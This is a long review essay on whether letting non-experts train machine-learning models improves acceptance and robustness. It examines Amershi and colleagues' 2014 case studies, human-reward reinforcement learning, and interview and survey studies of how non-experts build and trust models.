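# Interactive Machine Learning by Non-Experts: Does Involving People in Training Improve Acceptance and Robustness?

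## Training a model without expertise, and how acceptance and robustness are measured

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model over many small rounds, giving some input, seeing at once how the model changes, and responding. This lets people with no technical training build or adjust systems that sort photographs, filter messages or guide a robot. Advocates expect that people who help train a system will accept it more readily, and that the system will perform better on data unlike its training data. They usually cite *Power to the People*, a 2014 review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues. The claim about people's acceptance and the claim about the model's robustness each need their own evidence.

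### From long cycles to quick rounds

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, an algorithm learns from examples that pair an input with the correct output, called a label. It produces a model that can compute outputs for new inputs. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Features are the measurable properties of an input that a model uses to compute its output, such as the words in an email or the colours in a photograph.

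Specialists usually do most of the work of training a model. As Amershi and colleagues describe it, they collect data, choose features, pick an algorithm, tune its settings and check the result, often going back several steps. The people who know the subject, or who will use the system, supply data and comments. One team of specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists adjusted the settings and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. After such a long cycle, a model may have changed in many ways at once, which makes it hard to trace the effect of a particular comment.

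In interactive machine learning, updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after each input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (the change is small). A person can therefore try something, see its effect and try again without understanding how the algorithm works. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, add that the user primarily drives the process, even when the software selects some of the data for review. In pure active learning, by contrast, the algorithm selects every example and the person only labels them.

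Interactive machine learning differs from other machine learning in degree. Saleema Amershi has since said that she no longer much likes the term, because specialists also train models by looking at errors and trying again (*Human-Driven Machine Learning with Saleema Amershi*, Data Stories podcast). Interactive machine learning is still distinct in how fast this loop runs and what kind of person is in it.

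### One loop, step by step

Ware and colleagues used the term in *Interactive machine learning* (2001), but the standard example is Crayons, a program that Fails and Olsen presented in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003). They built it for designers who wanted to use a camera as an input device but knew nothing about image processing.

Suppose a designer wants a computer to follow a hand. She loads some photographs, creates two "crayons" called Skin and Background, and paints a little of each onto the first photograph. Every painted pixel becomes a labelled example. The program describes each pixel by about 175 features, mostly colour values of the pixel and of the small regions around it. It uses the painted pixels to train a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. The tree has to be ready within one to three seconds,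 and the program then shows its classification of the whole picture as a translucent tint over the photograph. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first tree classifies too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints more skin over the missed parts. The second tree finds most of the hand but also marks some background as skin, and she corrects that with a few more strokes. She then moves to the next photograph. Fails and Olsen call the cycle "paint, view, correct".

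To keep training short, the program looks for dividing points only in the middle fifth of each feature's values, which produces a weaker decision tree. Fails and Olsen accepted this because a designer who gets an answer in seconds can quickly correct the errors. Amershi and colleagues treat this trade-off as a general problem in the field, since rapid updates often reduce accuracy.

In a small test, five briefly trained users built classifiers for four tasks, working until each classifier agreed with hand-made labels on 98% of pixels. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for finding a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for finding skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. Users who painted little between rounds and frequently checked the results finished sooner than those who painted a lot. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five users are too few for statistical conclusions. The 98%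 was measured on the training photographs, so it does not show whether the classifiers were robust. The test also did not measure acceptance, such as whether users trusted their classifiers or would have kept using them.

### Who teaches, and with what

In this literature, a non-expert is a person without training in machine learning, who may be an expert in something else. Dudley and Kristensson cite systems for people who annotate animal behaviour, audit insurance claims or screen medical studies. *Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, treats similar subject-matter experts as teachers of the machine. The sort of non-expert an experiment recruits matters a good deal, because a claims auditor, who may know things that the training data do not contain, has much more to add than a volunteer who has never seen an insurance claim.

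Non-experts can also make mistakes when they teach a model. Dudley and Kristensson warn that one person's idea of a category can drift during a session and that two people may label the same item differently. People who do not notice their own mistakes will tend to blame the system for the poor model that results.

Painting pixels is one form of input among several:

| Input | What the person does | Example |
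|---|---|---|
| Labels | Gives the right answer for an example, or marks the model's answer right or wrong | Paints a pixel as skin |
| Features | Indicates which parts of the input should count, and how much | Links the word "job" to the résumé folder of an email sorter |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task for the system to copy | Guides a robot's arm to the right shelf |
| Rewards | Scores an action after the system has taken it | Gives a simulated cook a plus for picking up the flour |
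| Preferences | Picks the better of two outputs, or the more tolerable kind of error | Would rather see some spam than lose a real message |
| Design choices | Picks the algorithm, its settings or the data it may use | Chooses between two candidate models |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) divides feedback more finely, into six kinds for systems that learn from rewards, including corrections and verbal descriptions. Developers of language models mostly rely on one kind, the choice between two outputs. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner and colleagues consider this a very limited means of expression. For non-experts, the most important distinction is between label feedback and feature feedback. With label feedback, a person marks an answer as wrong, while with feature feedback they also give a reason, which can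 apply to thousands of examples they never look at.

All of these inputs are deliberate. Amershi and colleagues exclude websites that rearrange themselves based on a visitor's click history without the visitor's knowledge. Knox, in his course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, requires that the human "intentionally provides input, fulfilling a teaching role". In practice, the distinction between deliberate and unwitting input can be unclear. Dudley and Kristensson classify a tool for building contact groups as interactive, although it treats every contact the user passes over as an implied "no". The distinction is decisive for acceptance, because taking part in training can hardly change the attitude of someone who does not know they are taking part. It may matter little for robustness, since an algorithm can also learn from an unwitting click.

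### Measures of acceptance

Acceptance is willingness to use a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023), in *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 60 studies and found that most relied on self-reports. A typical questionnaire, in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), asks existing users whether they intend to keep using a product and everyone else whether they intend to start. Other questionnaires ask how much respondents trust a system, how satisfied they are with it, or how often they think it is right. This perceived accuracy can differ widely from the system's actual accuracy.

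Researchers can also measure acceptance through behaviour, by letting participants choose between an algorithm's answer and their own or by counting how often they take its advice. Outside the laboratory, a company can check who still uses the system months later. Researchers often call this behaviour "reliance". *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance is acting on that party's advice.

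People's stated trust in a system and their use of it can point in opposite directions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026) interviewed students about where they turn for help. The students trusted human experts more than AI, yet they avoided the experts for fear of looking incompetent and relied heavily on AI. One student said that AI makes mistakes but can be checked in private, and for that reason used it "way more than I probably should". In this group, a trust questionnaire would have recorded low acceptance and a usage log high acceptance. The interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they show that neither measure can substitute for the other.

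Users' satisfaction also does not always reflect the quality of the model. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities by acting them out and talking through them. Nineteen found the teaching easy, and 18 found it easy to correct what the system had learned. Their corrections made its programs about 17% more complete on average, but correctness rose by only about 7%, which could well be due to chance (p = 0.10). The ease ratings alone would have suggested a clearer success, although the result may understate what participants could have achieved, since most had time for just one round of correction. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) found that users judged models by their cost, confidence and complexity as well as their correctness, and that some actively wanted a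 complex model.

More often, the measures partly overlap. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Squaring the correlation gives 0.18, which means that differences in trust account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Experimenters use a similar share to express the size of an effect. Suppose one group gives a system feedback, another group does not, and both then rate their trust in it. Eta squared is the variation that goes with group membership divided by all the variation in the ratings:

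η² = SS_effect / SS_total

SS stands for a sum of squared deviations from an average. As Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, an eta squared of 0.13 means that group membership accounts for 13% of the variance. The total SS grows when an experiment varies several things at once, so plain eta squared is a poor basis for comparing studies. Generalized eta squared leaves out the variation that the other manipulated factors add but keeps the differences between individuals, which makes figures from differently designed experiments comparable. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Lakens recommends these benchmarks only as a last resort and prefers comparing an effect with others in the same literature.

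### Why more trust can be worse

A rise in trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a system gives correct advice in eight cases out of ten. Ann always follows it and makes two errors. Ben follows the eight correct answers, overrides the two wrong ones and makes no errors. Carla distrusts the system, rejects four of its correct answers and makes worse decisions on her own. Any simple count of agreement would rank Ann as the most accepting, even though Ben uses the system best.

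In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice, as Ann does, over-reliance, and rejecting right advice, as Carla does, under-reliance. Ben shows appropriate reliance. The matching attitude is calibrated trust, which is trust that corresponds to how well the system performs. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They argue that simple agreement with the system does not show this either, because a person who follows every recommendation from an accurate system will get good results without ever telling a right answer from a wrong one.

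If involvement raises trust among people like Carla, who show algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people), the change is welcome. The same increase would not benefit Ann, and it would do harm if her system were worse. A fall in trust after a training session is not necessarily a failure, because people who have watched a model make repeated mistakes may have learned how good it is.

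### Measures of robustness

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance on data that differ from its training data. Amershi, on Data Stories, recalled a model for predicting hospital readmissions that its makers had trained on adults but planned to use in a children's hospital, where the patients were very different. The simplest measure of robustness is the model's accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data minus its accuracy on data from a different source.

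In an invented example, a company trains a model to spot complaints in its own email. The model is right 92% of the time on that email but 70% of the time on email from a second company, a gap of 22 percentage points. Non-experts then give feedback, and the developers test the model again. The table shows three possible results.

| | Familiar data | Shifted data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
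| Result A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Result B | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| Result C | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

Result A is a real gain in robustness, although the model lost two points of accuracy on the first company's email. A developer who tested only on that email would conclude that the feedback had done harm. In Result B the model is more accurate on both companies' email but no more robust than before. Result C has the smallest gap, but only because the model got worse on the first company's email while getting no better on the second's, so a gap means little without both accuracies.

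Gaps of this kind often come from spurious features, which are parts of the input that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If the first company's web form adds the same footer to every complaint, a model can score well by detecting the footer. Testing on new email from the same company will not reveal the problem, because the footer is there too. Overfitting is a related fault in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples, such as incidental wording, and does worse on new data even from the same source.

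Non-experts could help or harm on both counts. Someone who knows how the company handles complaints can see that a footer is irrelevant, and feature feedback lets her tell the model so. But a person who corrects errors one at a time sees only the errors in front of her, and may fit the model more and more closely to a few cases. Fails and Olsen acknowledged this risk, writing that the aim of a Crayons classifier was "not to predict the designer's intent into new situations" but to reflect it quickly in concrete examples. If the classifier failed later, the designer could paint corrections on new pictures, or use the painted pixels to train a more robust model offline. They also told designers who wanted a skin tracker to collect photographs with a variety of skin colours, and to vary the lighting if the tracker had to work in different light.

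## What Amershi and colleagues argued in 2014 and what their case studies measured

Amershi and colleagues wrote their 2014 article as an introduction to the field, and most of its argument concerns how to do research. They used a series of case studies to illustrate three propositions:

- Quick rounds of training tie users and systems together so closely that it is difficult to separate their effects on the model, or to study the system without its users.
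- Studying users can overturn the assumptions that designers build into learning systems, and can lead to better designs.
- Users can take on more of the work that specialists do, such as tuning settings, but researchers should carefully test new techniques with the people who might use them.

In the abstract, Amershi and colleagues write that studying users can result in "better user experiences and more effective learning systems". Anyone who cites the article for the view that involving users in training makes AI more acceptable and more robust has changed the cause from studying users to involving them, and the effects from user experience and effectiveness to acceptance and robustness.

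The article comes closer to the stronger claim in places. Amershi and colleagues write that giving users more control "can often improve a user's experience", and that for one system it can greatly improve attitudes towards the system. They report a gain in robustness in only one case, a study of simulated agents that learned from people's praise and criticism.

### The same belief in workplace research

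Some people recommend involvement as a route to acceptance without relying on the 2014 article. In *Look*, Schiffer, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) describe a German project that is developing AI for twelve industrial uses, such as inspecting metal filters for cars and adjusting the machines that make implantable medical textiles. They recommend bringing workers into development from the beginning "to build acceptance and trust into the system". Their 23 references do not include the 2014 article, so their paper is evidence that the belief is widespread but not that it came from Amershi and colleagues' work.

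Schiffer and colleagues did not test their recommendation. They list acceptance, openness and trust as topics for future research and propose questionnaires to measure them. They suggest involvement might help because a specialist who used to set up a complex machine may feel less competent once an AI system does it, but may feel valued if the system depends on knowledge that only she can supply. Their idea of involvement is also broader than interactive machine learning. It includes helping to develop the system and trying out prototypes, which a worker could do without training a model.

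### What the case studies measured

Some of the case studies in the 2014 article only recorded how people teach. Kaochar and colleagues (2011) let people teach a simulated drone by demonstration, example or feedback, while a hidden person controlled the drone's responses. Nobody taught by feedback alone. Stumpf and colleagues (2007) collected people's free-form suggestions for correcting an email sorter.

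The table below sorts the main studies that measured an outcome. The last column shows whether researchers compared people who took part in training to people who did not, or a model with people's input to one without it.

| Outcome | Case study | What the researchers compared | Involvement against none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Critiques of film recommendations | No comparison reported | No |
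| Liking | Music recommender with a tutorial | Users who learned more about the system with those who learned less | No |
| Annoyance and preference | Robot that asks its teacher questions | Four patterns of questioning | No |
| Willingness to contribute | Film ratings | Users who heard what their ratings were worth to others with users who did not | No |
| Label quality | Labelling of emails and activities | Different information shown to the labeller | No |
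| Model quality | CueFlik, a trainable image classifier | Different displays, and training with and without an undo function | No |
| Model quality | Simulated cook | Learning with and without guidance about future actions | No, both versions had human trainers |
| Model quality | Text classifier that explains its answers | Accuracy before and after people's changes | Yes, for accuracy |
| Model quality | EnsembleMatrix, a tool for combining classifiers | People's combinations with the best published ones | Only indirectly |
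| Robustness | Simulated robot trained by reward | Different settings of the learning algorithm | No |

None of these studies compared the attitudes of people who had trained a system with those of people who had only used it. The two that came closest to comparing involvement with no involvement both measured accuracy. In the EnsembleMatrix study, Talbot and colleagues (2009) asked people ranging from novices to experts to combine ready-made classifiers by adjusting the weight given to each. Within an hour, they matched the best published combinations for the same data. This is good evidence that a well-designed tool saves work. But specialists had presumably worked hard on the published combinations, so the study compared two kinds of human input.

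The simulated cook shows the benefit of studying users more clearly. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had people train it to bake a cake by giving it rewards of different sizes. People could attach a reward to a particular object, but the researchers told them they could not tell the cook which action to take. Some tried anyway, for instance by rewarding an empty bowl that they wanted the cook to pick up. The program originally misinterpreted such rewards. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed it to treat them as guidance, the cook learned significantly better, even though the trainers' habits had not changed.

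Giving users more information does not always help. Rosenthal and Dey (2010) varied the information a system displayed with its requests for labels. People labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the system's predicted label, but not its uncertainty about that prediction.

### Film critiques

The figures that look most like evidence of acceptance come from MovieLens, a film recommendation website that the University of Minnesota runs for research. Vig, Sen and Riedl (2011) built a tool that let users critique a recommendation with requests such as "Like this, but less violent". The tool then used tags that users had given to films to look for similar films that fitted the request. In a user study, 89% of participants said they liked the tool and 79% asked for it to become a permanent feature.

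Amershi and colleagues conclude from this case that control can greatly improve users' attitudes towards a learning system. The two percentages do not fully support this conclusion, because they measure what people thought of a new feature after trying it, and there is no matching figure for the recommender without the feature. People often like an extra option, and many would probably have welcomed other improvements too, such as a better search box.

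The critiques also may not count as training. Amershi and colleagues describe a critique as changing which films the program looks for next, and they do not report that it changes the underlying model. The study therefore suggests that people like being able to steer a system's output, but it does not show whether they would feel the same about training the system.

### Robots that ask questions

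Active learning usually reduces the number of labels a program needs, because the program picks the examples it asks about. Amershi and colleagues use a robot study to argue that people dislike being questioned this way. They report that the constant questions annoyed the robot's teachers, and that some said they stopped thinking about what they were teaching.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people to teach concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. Each concept was a rule about a pair of coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pair with a pink triangle on top and a square below. The 24 shapes could form 24 × 23 = 552 ordered pairs. The teacher laid out a pair, then either told Simon whether it was a house or asked Simon to guess.

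After each example, Simon kept the rules that best fitted everything it had seen so far. To choose a question, it looked for a pair on which the remaining rules disagreed as much as possible. If half of them classified a pair as a house and half did not, the answer would eliminate half of the rules. Every participant taught Simon in four ways:

- Simon asked no questions.
- Simon asked a question after every example.
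- Simon asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing, or when fewer than about a fifth of the possible pairs could still teach it something.
- Simon asked only when the teacher invited a question.

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 participants taught it the exact rule. Simon learned significantly better with each of the three kinds of questioning, and Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference among the three. Asking questions less often therefore did not measurably reduce learning, although a harder task might have revealed a reduction.

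Cakmak and colleagues' findings about people's attitudes are milder than the account in the 2014 article. Participants preferred all three kinds of questioning, including the constant kind, to a robot that asked nothing. They thought the questions made Simon seem more intelligent, and several praised the constant questions for making teaching easy. Others felt bombarded or thought they had become less important to the process. Occasional questioning eased the annoyance, but participants disagreed about who should control it. Asked to choose between the two occasional kinds, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves. The rest liked leaving the timing to Simon, which took less effort and felt more balanced.

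Two features of the design make the preference for questions less certain. All participants began with the version without questions, so they had more practice when they reached the others. Each version was also used to teach a different concept, and some participants found certain concepts easier to teach. Either could explain part of the difference in ratings.

Participants' trust in Simon was better calibrated when the robot asked questions. After each session, they estimated how many future examples it would classify correctly. They overestimated its accuracy when it had asked no questions. When it had asked questions, their estimates were more accurate, though somewhat too low. A question shows the teacher what the robot has not yet learned, so a teacher who hears none may stop too early. Underestimating Simon's accuracy also led people to keep teaching after it had learned the rule.

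Later studies also found that the choice of questions affects the teacher as well as the robot. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki tested three ways of choosing questions with 26 people and found that a hybrid balanced the robot's learning and the teacher's workload well. In a study by Cakmak and Thomaz that Georgia Tech publicised, 72% of participants rated feature questions as the smartest. These questions ask whether a property such as colour matters. Everyone in all of these experiments taught the robot, so the results can help a designer choose how to involve people but cannot show whether involvement increases acceptance.

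### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

The 2014 article's evidence on robustness comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Programmers usually write the rule that determines the reward. In the studies Amershi and colleagues describe, a person watched the agent and supplied the reward, for instance by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1.

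The designer must decide how much weight the agent gives to rewards it expects later. A number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor and written γ, sets this weight:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and researchers call the agent myopic. If γ is close to 1, rewards many steps away count almost as much as the next one.

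Programmers who write their own reward rules usually set γ close to 1. This can fail badly with human trainers, because people give more praise than criticism. Thomaz and Breazeal found that 16 of their 18 trainers rewarded the cook more often than they punished it, even in the first quarter of training, when it usually performed worst. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents on two other tasks, and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward and one had given equal amounts. Eight of them had trained Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game, and still gave those agents more praise than criticism.

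Suppose that a trainer gives +1 for every step, and that the session ends when the agent reaches its goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that wanders around for ever can expect

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

An agent that reaches the goal in five steps can expect

1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 ≈ 4.9

Wandering is worth about twenty times as much, so an agent that maximises this value will avoid the goal. The trainer could make up the difference with a bonus on arrival, but it would have to be very large:

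| Discount factor γ | Wandering for ever | Reaching the goal in five steps | Bonus needed at the goal to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.9 | 99 |

Although real trainers do not praise every step, the problem arises whenever the agent can repeat a loop of actions that brings more praise than criticism overall. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

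They looked for the effect in two experiments. In one, they trained new agents with different discount factors (γ) on the rewards that 19 people had given while training a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The agents got the worst possible score with all 19 sets of rewards at γ = 1 and with 18 sets at γ = 0.99. They collected more predicted reward as their driving got worse. However, the original trainers had worked with a myopic agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

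The other experiment removed this objection. Knox and Stone set the discount factor, γ, before training began, and recruited people online to train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. Among the 42 trainers whose results were used, success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference was significant between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) but not between 0 and 0.7. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards contained at least one positive circuit. One trainer reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

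These trainers encouraged the robot much as one might encourage a child or a dog. That is acceptable teaching by ordinary standards, but under the standard algorithm it gave the robot an incentive to stay away from the water. Human involvement can therefore make a system fail when its designers assume that people give rewards the way a programmer would.

### The remedy and its test of robustness

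Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this problem by keeping their agents short-sighted. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) compare such an agent to a pet or a young child, who wants whatever is rewarding now. The drawback is that the trainer has to "micromanage" the agent, because rewards for single steps can teach it which way to turn on each square but not that the goal is to reach the water.

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found a way to use a high discount factor. They made the goal lead straight back to the start, so that reaching it no longer ended the praise. In the example above, an agent that reaches the goal every five steps now also receives +1 for ever, which is worth 100, the same as wandering. If the trainer adds one extra point each time the agent arrives, the value of going to the goal rises to about 120, so a small difference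 in praise is enough to make the agent prefer the goal.

With this change, agents with γ = 0.99 learned about as well as myopic ones. To test whether they had learned anything more, Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the water five times within 300 steps and put them in situations that differed from their training.

They started each agent from ten squares off the shortest route. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Agents with different discount factors may have explored these squares to different extents during training, which could explain some of the difference.

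In the other, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route near the water, so an agent had to find another way round. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 succeeded, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

This is the only direct result about robustness in the 2014 article. It shows that one algorithm used people's feedback more effectively than another. It cannot show whether human involvement made the agents more or less robust, because all of them had human trainers. Knox and Stone varied the discount factor and did not include agents that learned from a programmer's reward rule.

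The remedy also relied on the small size of the maze. The program could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about forty times during each step, which would be impossible in most realistic tasks. Knox and Stone therefore tried a method that concentrates on squares near the agent, as many practical algorithms do. The median number of steps the agent needed to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause, because frequently updated squares come to look more valuable and draw the agent back to places it already knows. Knox and Stone (2014) later wrote that the remedy reduces the problems caused by praise and resolves them in some cases.

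### How much the article can support

Amershi and colleagues state that they selected cases to highlight the user's role and did not survey the literature exhaustively. Each of the four authors had worked on at least one of the studies in the article. That is common in an introduction to a field, but it means that the number of favourable cases does not show how often involvement helps, because readers cannot tell how many studies with disappointing results the article omits.

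Amershi and colleagues also reported some unfavourable findings. Most people who used the self-explaining text classifier improved its accuracy, but all of them ran into difficulties. In their conclusion, they warn that more control and more transparency "do not automatically result in better systems", and that users may not always want them. They also cite Blackwell (2002), whose research suggests that people put effort into a complex task only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. On that view, someone who depends on an email sorter every day might gladly spend an hour improving it, but someone who only wants background music for the evening would find that a nuisance.

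The 2014 article contains no study that fairly tests whether involving people in training improves acceptance or robustness. A fair test of acceptance would give two groups the same finished model after letting only one of them take part in training, or believe that it had. A test of robustness would compare how models trained with and without people's input perform on unfamiliar data.

Even a well-controlled experiment would be hard to generalise from. Amershi and colleagues point out that when an interactive system fails, it is often difficult to tell whether the interface, the algorithm or the combination of the two is at fault. In the maze experiments, for example, a researcher who had tried only γ = 1 with the original maze would probably have concluded that ordinary people cannot teach a robot by reward, but people with no more training succeeded once the algorithm suited the way they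 teach.

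## Interviews and surveys: what people want and how non-experts build models

Interviews and surveys can show whether people want to take part in training a model, and what they tend to get right and wrong when they do, although they cannot provide the fair test that the 2014 article lacks. These findings matter for robustness as well as acceptance, because people who never think about unfamiliar data are unlikely to prepare a model for it.

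### Free-form feedback on an email sorter

Most learning systems accept only label feedback from their users. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) allowed other kinds of feedback too. They gave pens and a stack of printed emails to 13 students with no computer science background. The emails came from an Enron employee, who had sorted them into folders named Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Each printout showed the folder an algorithm had predicted and explained the prediction with a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email. The researchers used paper because people comment more freely on something that looks unfinished.

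The researchers told the students that a "virtual email assistant" was still evolving and asked them to help improve it. In fact, the researchers had run the algorithms beforehand, and nothing the students wrote changed the predictions.

In three 15-minute sessions per student, the researchers collected 499 remarks. Of these, 161 suggested a change, 100 criticised an explanation without suggesting one and 94 were favourable. Only one expressed trust in the system. Stumpf and colleagues then sorted the criticisms and suggestions more finely, which gave 331 proposed changes:

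| Proposed change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different features | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change the algorithm, and other proposals | 16% | List as many negative keywords as positive ones |
| Adjust the weight of a feature | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat punctuation errors as a sign of a personal message |
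| Combine features | 5% | Recognise a first and last name together |
| Use relations between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |

A student who could only correct the folder could not have expressed any of this. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of the time could use 27% of the proposals without major changes, and another 24% with more difficulty. Filing replies with the original message was among the hard cases, because standard email sorters processed each message separately.

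About two thirds of the proposals relied on knowledge of English or common sense, much of which a modern language model would already have. The 15% that relied on facts about Enron, such as who its chief executive was, may be a better guide to what a non-expert can still add.

The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the predicted folder for 28% of the emails, correctly for 22% and wrongly for 6%, so roughly one correction in five was an error. A correction counted as right if it agreed with the Enron employee, whose filing habits the students knew only from 40 sample messages. People sorting their own email would presumably do better.

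The students' corrections brought accuracy to 71–72% with all three kinds of explanation. That is well above the 60% that the weaker of the two algorithms had scored on the full set of emails, but below the 75% that the stronger one had scored without any help. The comparison is rough, because each student saw only some of the emails.

Stumpf and colleagues concluded that people readily give a lot of feedback. However, a researcher was handing the students one email after another and asking for comments, which is very different from clearing an inbox on a busy morning. Stumpf and colleagues themselves suspected that users might stop teaching a system once it became fairly accurate, because the remaining errors would be harder to spot and less worth correcting. Someone with more at stake, such as a lawyer training a program to find documents for a court case, might persist longer.

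### How non-experts build models for their own use

Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, looked for people who already had a reason to train a model. They interviewed 14 non-experts and 10 professional consultants whom non-experts had hired, and surveyed another 98 non-experts online. They defined non-experts as people who were building a model for their own purposes and had no degree in machine learning, artificial intelligence, statistics or mathematics.

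Most people in the group were trained software engineers, though it also included a botanist, a human resources manager and an artist who made wearable robots. Only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program at all. Yang and colleagues had recruited partly through online forums for machine learning hobbyists and a large technology company's mailing lists. People with less technical training would probably struggle at least as much with the problems described below.

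Most participants used publicly available toolkits rather than the interactive systems that researchers build for quick rounds of training. The study therefore describes the habits people would bring to an interactive system, but it cannot show how well such a system would correct those habits.

Many non-experts started with a dataset and only a vague idea of what to do with it. They looked for a published example that resembled their problem, put in their own data and made adjustments until the accuracy seemed good enough. If it never did, they often changed the goal. Almost half of the survey respondents tried only one algorithm.

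When a model stopped improving, non-experts usually added more data or more features. Nobody in the interviews or the survey had removed or simplified a feature while trying to fix a model. This is a bad sign for robustness, because a spurious feature will stay in a model if its builder only adds things. The consultants, by contrast, started with a simple model and changed one component at a time, so that they could tell which change had caused a problem.

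Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. This measure can mislead even on familiar data. Suppose three out of 100 machines break down each month. A model that always predicts "no breakdown" is 97% accurate but never warns of a breakdown.

None of the non-experts mentioned overfitting or worried about how a model would perform on new data. Yang and colleagues found a number of cases where people deployed a model once its accuracy "looked good", unaware of likely problems such as bias and overfitting. They do not report how many cases they found or how the models later performed, so the amount of harm is unknown. The consultants, by contrast, set checks at each stage and watched a new model for weeks after deployment.

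A narrow model is sometimes good enough. One hobbyist trained a program to recognise sounds in his home, such as the signal from a microwave when it finishes. The program worked only in that home, but he did not need it anywhere else. Robustness would have helped him only if he moved house or gave the program to a friend.

All 14 non-experts interviewed in the study were confident that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. The consultants believed that trust depended on how involved the clients had been. To win that trust, they showed clients the model after every round of changes and kept the algorithm explainable, even when this made it perform worse.

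Yang and colleagues suggest that involvement may have increased trust, and recommend testing the idea. But people who do not know how models fail also have little reason to doubt them, and the interviews fit this explanation just as well. The consultants were also judging their own way of dealing with clients. Whatever the cause, people who confidently deployed flawed models trusted them too much.

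To prevent such mistakes, Yang and colleagues sketched a tool that would make users choose test cases before training began. It would warn them if the selection was lopsided, such as only positive examples, and would later show the model's answer to each case instead of a single percentage. They left testing this idea to future research. Choosing cases by hand could make people think harder about what they want from a model, though they might still overlook the unfamiliar situations in which it fails.

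### Trust in models that other people trained

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) examined whether it matters who trained an AI system. The study used short descriptions of two decisions, one about a customer's meal plan and one about a prison sentence. The descriptions also varied in six other ways, including whether a team of data scientists had trained the AI model or software had built it automatically. Each of the seven factors, including the type of decision, had two versions, which gave 2⁷ = 128 descriptions. The 320 participants, recruited online, each rated one description of each decision, so each description received five ratings.

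Ashoori and Weisz measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, which sets aside the variance that goes with the other factors:

partial η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

The error term is the variation that the factors in the analysis leave unexplained. The table gives the results for overall trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Factor | Average ratings | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
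| Information about training and testing | Available 2.4, unavailable 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Type of decision | Meal plan 2.4, prison sentence 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Model's reasoning | Open to inspection 2.4, hidden 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Trainer | Data scientists 2.3, automatic 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Decisions about other people | Visible 2.3, hidden 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Final decision | Human 2.3, AI 2.2 | Below 0.01, not significant |
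| Model's confidence | Shown 2.3, hidden 2.2 | Below 0.01, not significant |

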